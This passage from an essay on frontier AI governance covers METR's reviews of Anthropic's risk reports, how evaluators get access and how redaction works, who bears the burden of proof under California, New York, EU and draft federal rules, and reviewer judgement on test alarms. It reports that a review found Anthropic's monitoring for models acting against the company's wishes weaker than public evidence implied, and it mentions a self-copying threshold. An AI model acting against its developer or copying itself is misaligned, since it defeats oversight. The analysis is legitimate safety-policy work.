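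Both assessments can be correct. A commitment to pause that the company would not have honoured gave little protection, so dropping it did little direct harm to safety. But dropping it gave people a reason to doubt the company's later promises, and a provisional restriction works only if people believe the company will confirm or lift it on the stated terms. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week training delay probably doesn't qualify, if Lifland is right that it set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

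### What outside reviewers can do

Independent evaluators could limit this discretion if they see enough of the evidence and can publish what they think. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

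In October METR reviewed a different part of the August report, where Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

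This gives little reassurance about later models, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as models improve, and because the review appeared three months after the date it covered.

AI companies give outside evaluators access on quite different terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI described narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

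| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Can require narrow redactions, with no veto |
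| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. A critical review published when the company could have vetoed it is fairly credible, but the veto makes a run of favourable reviews hard to interpret. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company blocks half of those. Only a third of the published reviews would be critical, and readers would think better of the company than they should. The right to disclose redactions, which METR had in November, is therefore useful even when the redacted material stays secret.

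Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with employees of those companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

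Gyges is right that evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and no evaluator at either AI company can stop a release. The claim that evaluators are dependent on the companies is harder to support, since METR has twice published that an Anthropic report did not justify the confidence it expressed. That could change if an evaluator began to fear losing access over its next criticism. Anthropic's rules for formal external reviewers exclude people with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but they don't exclude friends.

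### Who has to prove what in law

A law could move the decision, or at least the burden of proof, away from the developer, but the main laws on frontier models mostly leave both with the developer.

| Law or proposal | Who has to show what | Could weak evidence stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state has to show that a developer broke the act or its own published framework | Only if the framework itself requires it |
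| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The state has to show a breach of similar duties | Only if the framework itself requires it |
| EU code of practice | The developer has to determine that the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Yes, in principle |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government has to show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | No |

Under California's act, the attorney general could take action against a company that released a model in breach of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A framework that leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" is very hard to violate, so the act gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation. In the running example, delaying the launch costs 38 million dollars a week, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of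 about four and a half hours of delay.

The framework with legal force may also be a different document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it, not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's official framework under California's act. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, perhaps including the rule to halt development at Critical.

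New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That might have let the state act on modest evidence. The final amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. From January 2027, developers must publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither deadline helps to stop a launch, because an incident has to happen first.

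The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule-out standard. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin that allows for factors such as weak elicitation and improvements after testing. An inconclusive result can therefore count against release. The company still writes its own definition of "acceptable", but under the EU's AI Act the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the act's requirements.

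Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic said the wording on state law was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

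"Imminent" may be an even higher standard than it sounds. In the running example, a model that is certainly dangerous has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year, or about 0.4 percent within a month. A judge could reasonably find that no catastrophe is imminent, even though releasing the model would bring an expected loss of 25 billion dollars. The bill would thus require proof about the harm, but tests can usually prove the capability at most. OpenAI's evidence on 7 August would have failed this standard, and even its demonstrations in September might have.

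Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government effectively shut down Fable 5 based on what the company describes as verbal evidence of one narrow trick. A better law could require stronger proof for stricter restrictions. For example, an agency might be able to order two weeks of gated access based on one credible test, but have to convince a court before extending that restriction or blocking the release entirely.

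### Fixed rules and judgement

Fixed rules are hard to bend, but false alarms can trigger them. If a policy requires gated access after any alarm, nobody can argue it away the night before a launch, but a high score caused by a leaked answer key will trigger it just as a dangerous model would. People who can use their judgement would read the logs and dismiss that false alarm, but under pressure they might also dismiss a real one.

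The running example shows how good the reviewers' judgement has to be. Of 10,000 models, the test flags 1,990 safe ones and 45 dangerous ones. Each safe model that reviewers clear saves 200 million dollars. Each dangerous one they clear adds 19.8 billion in expected losses, because gated access would have prevented 20 billion in losses at a cost of 200 million. Clearing three-quarters of the flagged safe models would save about 300 billion dollars, but clearing 15 of the 45 dangerous ones as well would cancel nearly all of that saving. With these numbers, letting reviewers overrule the test saves money only if they are at least 2.2 times as likely to clear a flagged safe model as a dangerous one. Reviewers who mainly want to launch, and clear both kinds equally often, do worse than the automatic rule.

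Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also argues that nobody can build safety standards on judgement while it stays opaque. Companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, so Cotra thinks the current talk of auditing them is premature. This is a strong argument for writing down the evidence and reasoning, but a weaker one for fixed score limits, because researchers don't yet know enough to say where most of them should be. Anthropic, for example, set a precise first threshold for self-copying and later judged it to be wrong.

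A developer can use a rule for the first response and judgement for exceptions. An alarm would automatically trigger a mild restriction. Executives could tighten it whenever they liked, but could loosen it only with written reasons and the consent of somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Anthropic already has a similar requirement. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on what rivals are doing. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

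A company could also test its reviewers before relying on them. It could give them logs from past alarms with the models' names removed. Some logs would come from models everybody now considers harmless, and others from models with a proven dangerous ability. The company would then count how many models of each kind the reviewers would have cleared.
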